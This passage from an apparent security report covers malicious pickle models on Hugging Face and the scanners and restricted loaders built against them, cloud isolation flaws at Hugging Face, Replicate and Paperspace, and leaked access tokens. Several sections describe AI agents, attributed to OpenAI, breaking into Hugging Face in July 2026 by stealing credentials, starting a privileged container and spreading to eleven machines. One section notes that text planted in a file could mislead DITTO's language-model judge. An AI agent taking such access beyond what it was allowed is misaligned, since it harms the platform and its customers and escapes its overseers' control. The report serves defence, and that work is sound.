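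- One model claimed to be a version of Alibaba's Qwen2 and should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes. It tried to give an outsider control of the user's machine. It stayed up for three days without any of the platform's scanners flagging it, and had 108 downloads.
- Another posed as a small add-on for an existing model. It collected information about the computer, including environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys, and sent it to outside servers.
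- A third imitated a small language model and opened a command program on the user's machine. ModelShield caught it within an hour of its upload, but it already had 126 downloads.
- The last claimed to be a Llama model. It looked for login details in the user's command history and also tried to give an outsider control. ModelShield caught it after three hours.

Ali and Case don't report any victims. The download counts don't show whether there were any, because they may include automatic downloads by scanners and other programs, and a harmful file does nothing until someone loads it. The fake Qwen2 model also used a packaging trick that researchers had previously published, and Ali and Case believe this was the trick's first known use in a real attack.

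Of the 41 models in the original scan, 22 ran their hidden code during loading, and the other 19 ran it only when someone used the model. A lab that monitors a model only while it loads could miss nearly half of these attacks.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI, another company that sells scanners, had flagged as unsafe. They found that 3,757 of these models (22.1%) were mentioned in at least one open-source project, and that none of the common coding patterns they identified included a check on where the model came from. This is good evidence that developers don't react much to warnings. However, the 16,977 figure is not a count of attacks, because Protect AI's list covers risky features as well as confirmed malware, and the researchers did not re-examine each model.

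### Safer formats and restricted loading

The simplest defence against malicious pickle files is to use safetensors instead. The format stores weights and a description of how they are arranged, and has no instruction for running a function. Independent security audits have supported its design. Hugging Face offers a service that converts pickle files to safetensors, though the service must itself handle the untrusted file.

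Safetensors protects only the weights. Someone who loads a safetensors model can still run harmful custom code from the same repository, and many owners keep the old pickle file alongside the new one, where an older script may load it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 paper from the Politecnico di Milano, reports several previously unknown flaws that let attackers run code, including in frameworks that advertised secure settings. It concludes that a file format can't guarantee safe loading. That seems right, since any program that reads a file can have bugs, but a format without instructions still removes the easiest method of attack.

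Many people still have to use pickle because the model they want comes in no other format. For them, PyTorch has a restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, that lets a pickle file use only a short list of approved functions. Because the loader blocks everything else, an attacker can't succeed just by finding a dangerous function that nobody thought to ban.

The approved list also blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the restricted loader would reject. When that happens, users are tempted to turn the protection off, and sometimes a library's developers have already done it for them. The developers of Flair, a text-analysis library, switched the restriction off in its loading function because their models wouldn't open otherwise.

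PickleBall, a tool Kellas and colleagues built, tries to solve this by making a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyzes the library's source code to work out which functions a harmless model from that library would need, and blocks everything else. In their tests, it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones, with little delay.

This is a clear improvement on a single list for everyone, but PickleBall still blocked about one harmless model in five. According to Qin and colleagues, 36 of the 51 blocked models belonged to YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models. Some of these models need a general-purpose Python function that attackers also use, so a list of allowed functions can't separate them from malicious models. An attacker might also do harm by combining allowed functions.

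### What scanners catch and miss

A scanner inspects a model, usually without running it, and warns the user about anything suspicious. Hugging Face scans each upload with several tools, including PickleScan for pickle files, a general virus scanner, and products from Protect AI and JFrog. When Siddiq and colleagues reviewed five platforms in October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one with documented automatic scanning. None of the five fully isolated custom code when a user loaded a model.

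Most scanners for pickle files look for the names of dangerous functions. Both attackers and researchers have got files past these scanners. A list of dangerous names is never complete, because Python and its libraries contain many functions that can do the same job. A scanner may also fail to open a file that the user's software can open. Ali and Case tested four existing scanners against 29 published ways of hiding code, and none caught them all.

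The table shows how well some scanners did in two recent tests. Qin and colleagues compared their scanner, DITTO, with three others on PickleBench, a benchmark they built with 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The last column shows how many of the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face each scanner caught in Ali and Case's test.

| Scanner | PickleBench files it could scan | Harmless models wrongly flagged | Malicious models missed | Share of the 41 Hugging Face models caught |
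|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 29% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 56% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 80% |
| ModelAudit | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 93% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | Not tested |

PickleScan missed nothing in one test and 44% in the other, partly because PickleBench's error rates ignore files that a scanner couldn't open. The models on Hugging Face also used functions that weren't on PickleScan's list. The second test is probably a better guide to what happens when someone is trying to avoid detection. But it favours ModelShield, which caught all 41 models because Ali and Case used it to find them.

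DITTO has the best error rates in the table. It works out what a pickle file would do without running the dangerous steps, then uses a language model to judge whether the steps look like normal loading. This lets it distinguish harmless from harmful uses of the same function.

DITTO's results call for caution because the researchers tested it on their own benchmark and the results depend a lot on the language model. When they replaced the usual model with the small GPT-4.1 nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, though these were obvious proofs of concept that did no real damage. An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the language model. One such attempt failed, but the researchers accept that a more sophisticated one might work.

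ModelShield monitors what a model does, which avoids the problem of hidden function names. Harmless models also open files and connect to the internet, so monitoring alone can raise false alarms. Ali and Case say that *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) monitored models as they loaded, and that 84% of the models it flagged were harmless. ModelShield tries to trace each action back to the model that caused it, and it raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models.

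ModelShield caught only 47 of the 84 malicious models in the same test. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, and most of those just printed a message. Others couldn't run because they were written for Windows or needed software that wasn't installed. An attacker could evade ModelShield by writing code that waits for a certain date or kind of machine. Ali and Case recommend using ModelShield together with scanners that read the file.

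### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate scanner will mostly raise false alarms if malicious files are rare enough. Suppose a hypothetical platform has 10,000 files, one of which is malicious, and its scanner catches 99% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, the scanner would flag about 100 harmless files and at most one malicious file.

The scanner will almost certainly catch the malicious file. It will also flag 1% of the 9,999 harmless files, which is about 100 false alarms. The chance that any particular alert is real is therefore:

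0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0098, or just under 1%

In this example, only about 1 alert in 100 is real, even though the scanner classifies 99% of files correctly. Catching every malicious file instead of 99% of them would hardly change that share, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 1 in 11. With DITTO's reported error rates, it would be about 1 in 71.

Ali and Case ran existing scanners on 10,000 Hugging Face models, and 565 were flagged by at least one scanner. They checked the flagged models by hand and confirmed only 8 as malicious, or about 1 in 71. ModelShield had caught 5 of the 8. The scanners may have missed other malicious models.

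Hugging Face's warnings have the same problem. Qin and colleagues studied a sample of popular new repositories in which 8,859 pickle files had a scan result. The platform had labelled 21 of these files "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Popular models are probably safer than average, so this doesn't mean the label is always wrong. But someone who regularly uses these models could reasonably learn to ignore it.

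Checking an alert properly takes skill and time. To find out whether Hugging Face's scanner was right to mark parts of one Flair model as suspicious, Kellas and colleagues had to go through the model's operations by hand and then read Flair's source code to see whether those operations were normal. The model was harmless, but it had more than a million downloads, and few of the people who downloaded it could have done the same check.

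## Platform services that process uploads, and the separation between customers

Hosting platforms often can't avoid opening model files they distrust, as an individual user can, because services such as previews and hosted inference depend on opening files from strangers. In 2024, the cloud security company Wiz found that Hugging Face would run a pickle model on its own machines even after its scanner had marked the file as dangerous, because so many users still relied on the format.

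A platform that processes uploaded files should expect some of them to run hidden code. The damage then depends mostly on what the machine that opened the file can reach.

### What each service opens

The table covers four common services. The last column shows what a harmful upload could reach in cases at Hugging Face between 2024 and 2026.

| Service | What the user supplies | What handles it | What it could reach |
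|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset preview | A dataset and its configuration file | A worker on a production cluster | The worker's own secrets and, through them, other internal systems |
| Format conversion | The name of a repository that holds a pickle model | A converter running in a Space | The access token of the platform's conversion bot, and other models sent for conversion |
| Hosted inference | A model | A container on a shared cluster | The cloud identity of the machine underneath, and some of the cluster's secrets |
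| Application build | A Dockerfile, the recipe for installing and starting a program | A build machine | A store that also held other customers' finished applications |

All of these services need some access to work. A converter has to download the model and send back the result, and a build machine has to save the application somewhere. The danger comes from giving the program broader access than a single job needs.

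### Hosted inference and Spaces at Hugging Face

Wiz's researchers tested whether a Hugging Face customer could get outside the space reserved for that customer's own work. They added hidden code to GPT-2, an old and freely available language model, and uploaded it as a private model. Then they asked it a question through the Inference API, which lets people try a model on its page. When Hugging Face loaded the model, the researchers could run commands inside its container. They also made a version that answered ordinary questions normally and ran a command only when a message contained a chosen keyword.

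The container ran on a cluster hosted by Amazon. Cloud companies provide a metadata service, an internal address where a machine can get information about itself, including temporary credentials. Amazon intends these credentials for the machine, but at Hugging Face the containers could request them too. The researchers used them to take on the machine's identity, list the cluster's programs and read some of its secrets. Wiz called this a common mistake that Amazon's default settings allowed.

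Wiz's two accounts of the result differ. Its main article says the secrets would have let an attacker move further through the cluster and that the researchers "could gain" access to other customers' models. Its database of cloud incidents says they did gain that access. The article is much more detailed, so its wording is probably more reliable. In both accounts this was a demonstration, and Wiz worked with Hugging Face on the repairs.

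The researchers then tested Spaces. A running Space was well confined, so they made their code run earlier, while the platform was still building the application. The build machine could reach an internal registry, which stores images, the packaged programs that containers start from. The registry also held other customers' images, and the build machine had permission to download or overwrite all of them. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application with an altered one, and Hugging Face would have started it as usual. Wiz doesn't report overwriting anyone's image.

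Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues related to the exploit, strengthened the separation around the areas where models run, and started using Wiz's products to look for weaknesses in its cloud systems. Wiz was therefore a supplier to Hugging Face by the time the two published their accounts, which gave both some reason to present the outcome favourably.

### The request queue at Replicate

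Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a similar test at Replicate, where customers upload a model packaged in a container with the software it needs. The researchers uploaded a container with their own code and gained full control inside it. Replicate had some sensible restrictions in place, so the container held no credentials for the cluster and the researchers could not easily break out to the machine underneath.

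The researchers' container shared a network with a trusted program that Replicate calls the director, which passes customers' requests to the models. The director kept an unencrypted connection open to a central queue of requests from many customers. From their container, the researchers could read this traffic and insert commands into it. They didn't need the queue's password because the director had already logged in.

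To demonstrate this without touching anyone else's data, the researchers targeted a request from a second account of their own. They received the question and the model's answer, and showed that they could change the answer. An attacker could have done the same to other customers, whose questions may contain personal information, and could also have sent questions to those customers' private models.

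Replicate staff members nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024) write in *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* that the company already knew it should encrypt this traffic. They say it had put the work off because it believed the containers' network isolation made encryption less urgent, and it had missed that the director and the model shared a network.

Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. It suggested removing the containers' low-level network privileges, and Replicate did so less than a day later, on February 2, which was enough to block the attack. Replicate has encrypted all internal traffic from model containers since February 20. nickstenning and colleagues found no evidence that anyone besides Wiz had known of the flaw or used it.

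### The service that made models safer

HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, also from 2024, concerns Hugging Face's service for converting pickle models to safetensors. Anyone could enter the name of any public repository, and an official bot would open a pull request there offering the converted model.

HiddenLayer, which sells model-scanning software, made a pickle model whose hidden code ran when the converter loaded it. The company tested this on its own copy of the converter and then on the live service, where the code contacted an outside server. The bot's access token was in the same environment, so an attacker could have stolen it and opened pull requests anywhere on the platform in the bot's name. HiddenLayer says it did not take the token.

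An intruder might also have stayed in the service and altered other people's models during conversion. The evidence for this is a little weaker because HiddenLayer tested it only on its own Space that imitated the converter, although that Space ran on the same kind of infrastructure as the real service.

The converter had one relevant check, which rejected a conversion if the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%. But the hidden code ran in the same program before the check, so it could switch the check off.

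This weakness was probably known a year earlier. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of safetensors, listed the project's conversion tool as vulnerable to code execution. HiddenLayer found that the hosted service used the project's conversion code. By 2024 the tool warned people who ran it themselves, but the hosted version loaded the file without asking for confirmation.

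The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and both Google and Microsoft had accepted some. HiddenLayer looked at each company's ten most downloaded models and found that those with an accepted change from the bot had 16.3 million downloads in the previous month. These figures measure how much people trusted the bot, not whether anyone had abused it, and HiddenLayer saw no sign of tampering in the popular Google model it used as an example. It warned Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could close the service or add safeguards, but doesn't report which repairs followed.

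### A flaw in the containers themselves

*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, presented by Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), describes a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit that affected several hosting companies at once. The toolkit lets programs in containers use Nvidia's graphics processors, and many AI clouds depend on it. A customer who uploaded a specially made container could get access to files on the machine running it.

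At Replicate, those files led the researchers to a password for the central request queue. Replicate's 2024 repairs had closed the network route to the queue, but the queue still served many customers, so a new way onto the machine again gave access to the same kind of data. At Paperspace, a service of the cloud company DigitalOcean, the files included credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines. Those credentials could give access to customers' secrets, models and source code.

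Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit, and the researchers worked with both hosting companies on their repairs. The researchers concluded that a container should never be the only barrier between customers.

### How a lab's models could be exposed or altered

In these cases, a platform opened a stranger's file, the program or machine that handled it had more access than the job required, and something valuable within reach was shared by many customers, such as a queue or a store of images. OpenAI's agents exploited the same combination when they entered Hugging Face through its preview workers in July 2026. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that companies give such data-processing systems almost no security attention because they think of them as plumbing.

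A lab can lose private weights this way without opening a suspicious file itself. An attacker uploads a model or dataset under an ordinary account, gets into the shared cluster and finds a credential that the platform uses to read private repositories. The lab's privacy settings don't help, because the platform's credential is meant to bypass them. Sometimes the attacker wouldn't need the weights. Someone with access to Replicate's queue could have queried a private model and, with enough answers, might have trained a passable imitation.

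If a lab had accepted a pull request from a hijacked conversion bot on one of its published models, the altered weights would have appeared under the lab's name, in a format that users regard as safe. Comparing fingerprints wouldn't have revealed the change, because a converted file never has the same fingerprint as the original. The lab would have had to load both files on an isolated machine and compare the weights, or do the conversion itself.

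An attacker who overwrote an image in the shared registry could have changed a lab's demonstration without modifying its repository, so the version history would have looked normal. Tampering with answers in a request queue would be even harder to trace, because the lab's files would all be intact.

### Controls, and what each would have stopped

Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core, or in the tools around it, can let a program escape its container. A virtual machine runs its own copy of the operating system on simulated hardware, so a program inside it has far fewer ways to reach the real machine. Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend virtual machines or hardened containers such as gVisor. Either would probably have contained an attack that used the flaw in Nvidia's toolkit.

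The conversion bot's token was inside the sandbox with the hidden code, so a virtual machine would not have protected it. The preview workers' secrets were exposed in the same way in 2026. The better remedy is to open the file in a program that has no secrets and pass the result to a separate program that has them. For example, the converter could have passed the finished safetensors file to another program, which would have checked it and opened the pull request.

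Blocking access to the cloud metadata service would have stopped Wiz's researchers from taking on the machine's identity in 2024. It would also have removed a step in July 2026, when the agents used the service to act as the machine they had entered and request further credentials. According to Elastic, a security software company, Hugging Face's list of permitted addresses stopped the agents' early attempts to make the dataset loader contact the metadata service. But the list applied only to addresses that the loader fetched, so it had no effect once the agents could run their own code. A block on the network would have covered requests from both the loader and the agents' code.

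Kubernetes can also enforce a rule against starting privileged containers, which have deep access to the machine they run on. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale, who works at the security firm SecureLayer7, closely reads Hugging Face's timeline and finds that no such rule was in force. A storage tool had permission to create containers anywhere in the cluster, and the agents used that permission to start a privileged one. They took over the machine it ran on and spread to eleven machines. Such a rule would have blocked this route, but an intruder can also do harm from an ordinary container that has permission to read the cluster's secrets.

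Giving each cluster its own credential limits how many clusters an attacker can control with one stolen credential. Hatagale reports that a single stored secret contained 136 keys, and that one of them, the shared connection tool's credential, gave the agents full control of two clusters within one second. If each cluster had used its own credential, the agents would have had to steal both. Each credential would still have given full control of its cluster unless Hugging Face had also reduced its permissions.

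Separate image stores for each customer, or a registry that lets each build write only its own customer's images, would have stopped the attack that Wiz found possible in Spaces. Wiz advised requiring a login even for internal registries. That helps only if the login limits which images a build can write, because a build machine with a password to the entire store could still overwrite every customer's images.

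Delinea's *Every credential was a read* supports putting most of the effort into secrets and permissions. It divides the agents' privilege escalation in Hugging Face's systems into twelve steps. In ten of them, the agents read something already available to them, usually a credential. In the other two, they used what they had read to create new credentials. Delinea sells credential management tools, so it has an interest in this interpretation, but the sequence of events supports it fairly well.

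### Hugging Face's repairs after July 2026

Hugging Face said on July 16 that it had closed the two routes into its preview workers, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It said it had also begun to replace other secrets as a precaution and had introduced stricter rules about what its clusters can run. Forkast and noze report that it also blocked containers from accessing the metadata service, and noze says the block now applies across the whole cluster.

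These repairs address the right weaknesses, but the July 16 statement describes them in only a few lines. It doesn't specify which clusters the stricter rules cover or whether preview workers now run in virtual machines, so a lab with private files on the platform would have reason to ask.

Wiz had already recommended the metadata repair to Hugging Face in 2024. The company wrote then that it had resolved everything related to the exploit, and Wiz mentioned that a yearly security test was under way to confirm the repairs. Two years later, containers in the part of the platform that handled datasets could still reach the metadata service. Hugging Face most likely fixed the inference service Wiz had tested but didn't apply the same change everywhere else. It may also have added clusters later with the old default.

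That history makes an independent check more valuable, but so far the evidence for the repairs comes from Hugging Face itself. The company said in July that it was working with outside forensic specialists to investigate the intrusion and review its security policies and procedures. Neither the company nor the specialists appears to have published the findings. Elastic and Forkast repeat the company's statements about the repairs but did not test them. CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI concerned the findings in OpenAI's report, not whether Hugging Face's clusters are now secure.

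### What stricter isolation costs

Some of these controls have few drawbacks. Blocking the metadata service or refusing privileged containers takes engineers' time, and a few internal tools may need changes, but users shouldn't notice any difference.

Starting a new virtual machine for every upload costs more, but a large platform could afford it for tasks that run on ordinary processors. If a platform previewed 100,000 datasets a day and each new virtual machine added three seconds, the extra machine time would be 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours. That is roughly three and a half machines running all day. Visitors would also wait slightly longer for a preview.

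Customers are much harder to separate in hosted inference, because graphics processors are expensive and platforms keep the price down by sharing them. A model that gets ten questions a day and takes five seconds to answer each would use a dedicated processor for 50 seconds out of 86,400, or about 0.06% of the time. Clearing the processor and reloading the model for each customer would waste less money but make people wait, and a large model can take minutes to load. Hugging Face already sells Inference Endpoints, which runs a customer's model on dedicated machines, but it can hardly offer the same to everyone who wants to try a model once.

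Limits on internet access would also break some legitimate work. Many applications download software while the platform builds them, and some Spaces exist to fetch information from other sites. A platform could let builds download only from approved sources, but someone would have to maintain the list and handle requests for exceptions.

Platforms can also reduce the risk by opening fewer kinds of file. Hugging Face considered banning pickle in 2024 but decided against it for the time being, because so many people used the format for harmless or experimental work. It admitted that supporting pickle was a burden on its engineers and complained that other large technology and security companies had contributed little to a solution. The choice seems easier for previews, because a platform could decline to preview a dataset whose configuration contains templates or points to files elsewhere,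 and the owner could still share it. Researchers with unusual data would lose some convenience, but the platform would no longer have to interpret instructions from an untrusted uploader to display a few rows.

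## Exposed access tokens

In May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents used access tokens that other people had exposed publicly. Such leaks often begin with an ordinary mistake, such as a researcher publishing a script without removing the token she used to test it.

### What a token permits

Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three kinds of token. A read token lets its holder download everything the owner can open, including private repositories. A write token also lets the holder change any repository the owner can change. A fine-grained token works only for the resources and actions the owner chose, such as reading one gated model.

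These tokens belong to individuals, while a lab's files usually belong to its organisation account. Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* lists four roles for organisation members: read, contributor, write and admin. Contributors can change only some of the organisation's repositories. A member's token can perform an action in the organisation only if both the token's permission and the member's role allow it.

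Suppose an engineer has the write role at her own lab and the read role at a partner company. Anyone who finds her write token can replace her lab's models and download the partner's private ones, but can't change the partner's files. The privacy of the partner's models therefore depends partly on how carefully she handles her token.

Hugging Face used to offer organisations tokens that weren't tied to any one member. It removed them in 2024, partly to make it easier to trace who had done what. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, organisations on its Enterprise plan have been able to create service accounts since June 2026. These accounts use only fine-grained tokens and belong to the organisation, so an automated program no longer needs to use an employee's account.

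| Token | What its finder could do to a lab |
|---|---|
| Read token of a lab employee | Download the private models and datasets that the employee can open |
| Write token of an employee with the read role | Download the lab's private files, but change none of them |
| Write token of an employee with the write or admin role | Download private files, replace public models and datasets, and publish new ones under the lab's name |
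| Fine-grained token for reading one gated model | Download that model |
| Fine-grained token for changing one repository | Replace the files in that repository |
| Short-lived token for an automated build | Replace the files in one repository, for about an hour |

### Tokens in public code and datasets

People most often expose secrets by typing them directly into code, according to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*. Secrets can also leak through notebooks, which combine code and its results, and through backups and cache files uploaded along with a project.

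*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes a November 2023 search by the security company Lasso. Lasso's researchers searched GitHub and Hugging Face for strings in the format of a Hugging Face token, then checked each string with Hugging Face's service for identifying a token's owner. They found 1,681 valid tokens, and the service also returned the permissions and organisations associated with them.

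The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft. Of the 1,681 tokens, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could write to an organisation's repositories. Lasso's researchers had full read and write access to the accounts behind the Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia language models. They could also change 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month and access more than ten thousand private models.

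Lasso's demonstration went further than most. The researchers created a new repository called "test" in Meta's Llama account, which proved that the token worked. They also downloaded a private Microsoft model with one of the old organisation tokens. Hugging Face had already announced the end of those tokens and blocked them from changing files, but they could still read files until Lasso reported the problem. Lanyado doesn't mention asking Meta or Microsoft for permission first. Both companies revoked their exposed tokens on the day Lasso told them.

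Two years later, Wiz started with a list of leading private AI companies, the Forbes AI 50, and searched for secrets they had leaked. Its *Exposure Report* leaves out a few companies with no presence on GitHub. Wiz found working secrets from 65% of the rest. It searched places that ordinary scanners often skip, such as old versions of files, the logs of automated builds, and employees' personal repositories. One company with 14 members on GitHub had leaked a secret even though it had no public repositories.

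The most serious case involving a model-hosting platform was a Hugging Face token that opened about 1,000 private models at a single company, which Wiz didn't have permission to name. The token was in a deleted fork (a copy of a repository under another account). GitHub can keep a fork's contents available after its owner deletes it. Wiz doesn't say whether the token also allowed changes to the models. Keys that the same company's employees held for a service that records training runs had also exposed the training data of many private models.

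Almost half of Wiz's warnings about these leaks either didn't reach the affected company or got no answer, often because the company had no official way to receive them.

Tokens also get into training data. In 2026, Truffle Security, which makes the scanner TruffleHog, searched Hugging Face's public datasets and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of them (Ayrey, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*). They included 787 Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights in an organisation. The true numbers are probably higher, because only about 670,000 of the 815,000 dataset repositories finished scanning without errors.

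Most of these tokens' owners had never uploaded a dataset containing their token. Typically, a developer leaves a token in public code, a research group copies that code into a large training set, and other people filter and republish the set. The developer can delete the token from the original file, but it remains in every copy. About 700 of the Hugging Face tokens had spread this way. In another 63 cases, the owner had put the token in their own repository. These 63 tokens included a write token from an administrator of several organisations that publish training data, and upload tokens from researchers at two AI labs.

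Chatbot conversations have become another source of leaks because some public datasets include them. Ayrey traced one key for Infura, a service for blockchain developers, from a single ChatGPT conversation to 1,131 datasets.

About 39% of the tokens Lasso found had write permission, compared with 30% of those Truffle Security found. The two companies searched different places, so the difference isn't good evidence of improvement.

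### Tokens in application settings and build systems

Programmers usually keep a token out of code by storing it in the application's settings. Outsiders then can't see it, but whoever runs the application has to protect it.

Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* reports that in May 2024 the company detected unauthorised access to its Spaces platform, involving the secrets of users' applications. The company suspected, but had not confirmed, that the intruder had been able to read some of those secrets. It revoked some tokens, emailed their owners, and told all users to consider replacing their keys.

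The disclosure doesn't explain how the intruder got in or whether anyone used a stolen token. TechTarget reported at the time that it was unclear how many users the incident had affected. The intrusion counts as an incident rather than a demonstration, but the public evidence doesn't establish that any lab lost a model.

In response, Hugging Face permanently removed organisation tokens, began using a key management service to protect Spaces secrets, and expanded its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens. It also reported the incident to law enforcement agencies and data protection authorities.

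Tools used with the platform can also expose tokens. Hugging Face maintains Gradio, a Python library for building a web page around a model. Tenable's *Gradio* (2026) describes a flaw in Gradio applications that had a Hugging Face login button but ran outside Hugging Face. These applications used a mock login, meant for testing, that relied on the token stored on the owner's machine. When a visitor logged in, Gradio put the owner's token in the visitor's browser cookie in an easily decoded form.

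Only applications that outsiders could reach over a network were at risk, but researchers commonly share unfinished demonstrations this way. The security company Tenable reported the flaw on February 11, 2026, and Gradio's developers had fixed it in version 6.6.0 by February 18. Tenable doesn't report that anyone stole a token.

An earlier set of flaws affected the automated jobs that test and publish Gradio itself. GitHub Security Lab (2024) found eight jobs that could run code from a stranger's proposed change before anyone reviewed it. Several had access to secrets, including a Hugging Face token, keys to an Amazon cloud account and tokens for publishing Spaces. One job had permission to write to every part of the project, though the researchers weren't sure an attacker could run code in it.

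A leak from Gradio's build system could affect far more people than the loss of one researcher's token, because a malicious release of Gradio or of Hugging Face's client library would run on the machines of everyone who installed it. The researchers reported the flaws on July 7, 2024, received a first reply on July 30, and published on September 25. They mention no theft and list no repair in their timeline.

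Even a token that never leaves the researcher's machine may be readable by others. According to Aikido (2026), a security company, Hugging Face's client library saved tokens in files that other users of the same computer could often open. Version 1.16.0 fixed this. The problem is minor on a personal laptop but more serious on a university cluster that hundreds of people share.

### Copying private files and replacing public ones

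A lab that publishes everything it makes would lose little if an outsider found one of its read tokens, because it has nothing private to copy. A write token for the same lab would be dangerous, because the outsider could replace files that many people download and trust. For a lab that keeps its best models secret, even a read token could lead to a very expensive loss.

The two kinds of damage also differ in how far a lab can repair them. Revoking a read token stops further downloads, but the lab cannot recall weights that a thief has already copied. If an attacker has replaced a file, the lab can restore the original from the repository's version history, but people who downloaded the altered file still have it and may have built other models on it.

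One link exposed a Microsoft research project to both kinds of damage. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that the researchers had published image-recognition models and told people to download them from a storage account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The link contained a shared access signature, an Azure token that lets people open files without an account and works similarly to a Hugging Face token.

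The researchers meant to share some models, but the link gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. That data included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link also granted "full control" rather than read-only access, so anyone who had it could delete or overwrite the files.

The ability to overwrite files was the greater danger to outsiders. According to Wiz, the models were in a pickle-based format, so an attacker could have added hidden code to all of them. Users who followed Microsoft's instructions would then have downloaded the altered files.

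Microsoft's researchers published a link containing an access token in July 2020, and in October 2021 they extended its expiry date to 2051. Wiz reported the link to Microsoft on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft revoked it two days later. Microsoft (2023) said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Microsoft's scanner had detected the link earlier, but the company had wrongly marked the alert as a false positive.

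Neither company reported that anyone had changed a model. Wiz showed that the permission existed but didn't use it to alter files. Earlier changes would be hard to rule out, because Azure records the use of such links only if the customer turns on logging for each storage account.

In none of these cases has anyone confirmed that an attacker replaced a lab's public model or dataset. According to Hugging Face, that includes the July 2026 incident, although OpenAI's agents had tokens with write permission. This is somewhat reassuring, since people have been leaking such tokens for years, but a careful replacement could easily have gone unnoticed.

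Criminals have already used stolen publishing tokens against AI software. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), a group called TeamPCP stole the publishing tokens for LiteLLM, a program that sends developers' requests to different AI models. The group got them by releasing a malicious version of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system installed automatically. On March 24, 2026, TeamPCP used the tokens to release two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

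The security company Hudson Rock estimated that the period of danger lasted roughly 40 minutes. It later analysed an archive of 433,909 stolen files and linked part of it to 2,488 corporate domains, though a domain's appearance in the archive doesn't prove that anyone later broke into that company. An attack on model weights would probably spread more slowly, because build systems install new software packages automatically and often, while people replace large models less often. But the first step would be the same, and users would still mistakenly trust an official release.

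### Limiting what a leaked token can do

Fine-grained tokens do the most to reduce the damage from a leak. If the engineer with access to two companies had used a token limited to a single dataset, whoever found it could have reached only that dataset. Hugging Face made them the default in 2024 and wrote that it planned to remove the broader "classic" tokens "in the near future", but it still offered classic tokens in 2026.

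Organisations also accept broad access tokens by default, according to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*. Administrators can refuse them, or require approval for each fine-grained token, but only on the paid Team and Enterprise plans. A small research group with a popular model and a free account therefore has to rely on each member to choose a fine-grained token.

Requiring administrators to approve tokens helps them notice any with more access than the task needs. They can also list the organisation's tokens to find ones that nobody has used or replaced for a long time. But the platform automatically approves tokens that administrators create for themselves, and administrators have the widest permissions. Approval also doesn't show whether the person using a token is its owner or a thief.

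A normal token works until someone cancels it, while a short-lived token expires on its own. With Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, introduced in June 2026, an automated build proves its identity at the start of each run and receives a token that lasts one hour. A token for publishing covers a single repository. The lab no longer has to keep a permanent token in its build settings, where an intruder could copy it and use it later.

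Publishing with a temporary token that lasts an hour would limit leaks like the ones GitHub Security Lab found possible at Gradio, but wouldn't prevent all of them. An attacker whose code runs inside the publishing job could still use the token, and an hour is enough time to replace a model. The job should therefore never run untrusted code, whatever kind of token it uses.

People who log in from their own computers can also get expiring tokens, because Hugging Face's command-line program now uses a browser login by default and saves a token that expires. The program renews the token for as long as the person keeps using it, so the main benefit is that forgotten tokens on old machines eventually stop working.

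Single sign-on lets a lab connect its Hugging Face organisation account to the system that manages its employees' other logins. The lab can then set people's roles from one place, so someone who has changed jobs is less likely to keep the write role. Single sign-on probably does less against a stolen token, because programs use the token in place of a login. It helps there by keeping the owner's role, and therefore the token's access, as limited as possible.

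### Why exposed tokens still worked in 2026

In 2023, Lanyado recommended that Hugging Face scan constantly for exposed tokens and either revoke them or warn their owners. The platform now runs TruffleHog on every upload. When the scanner finds a secret and confirms that it works, Hugging Face emails the user. It doesn't send an email if the check fails, and even a network error can make it fail. Users can also turn the emails off.

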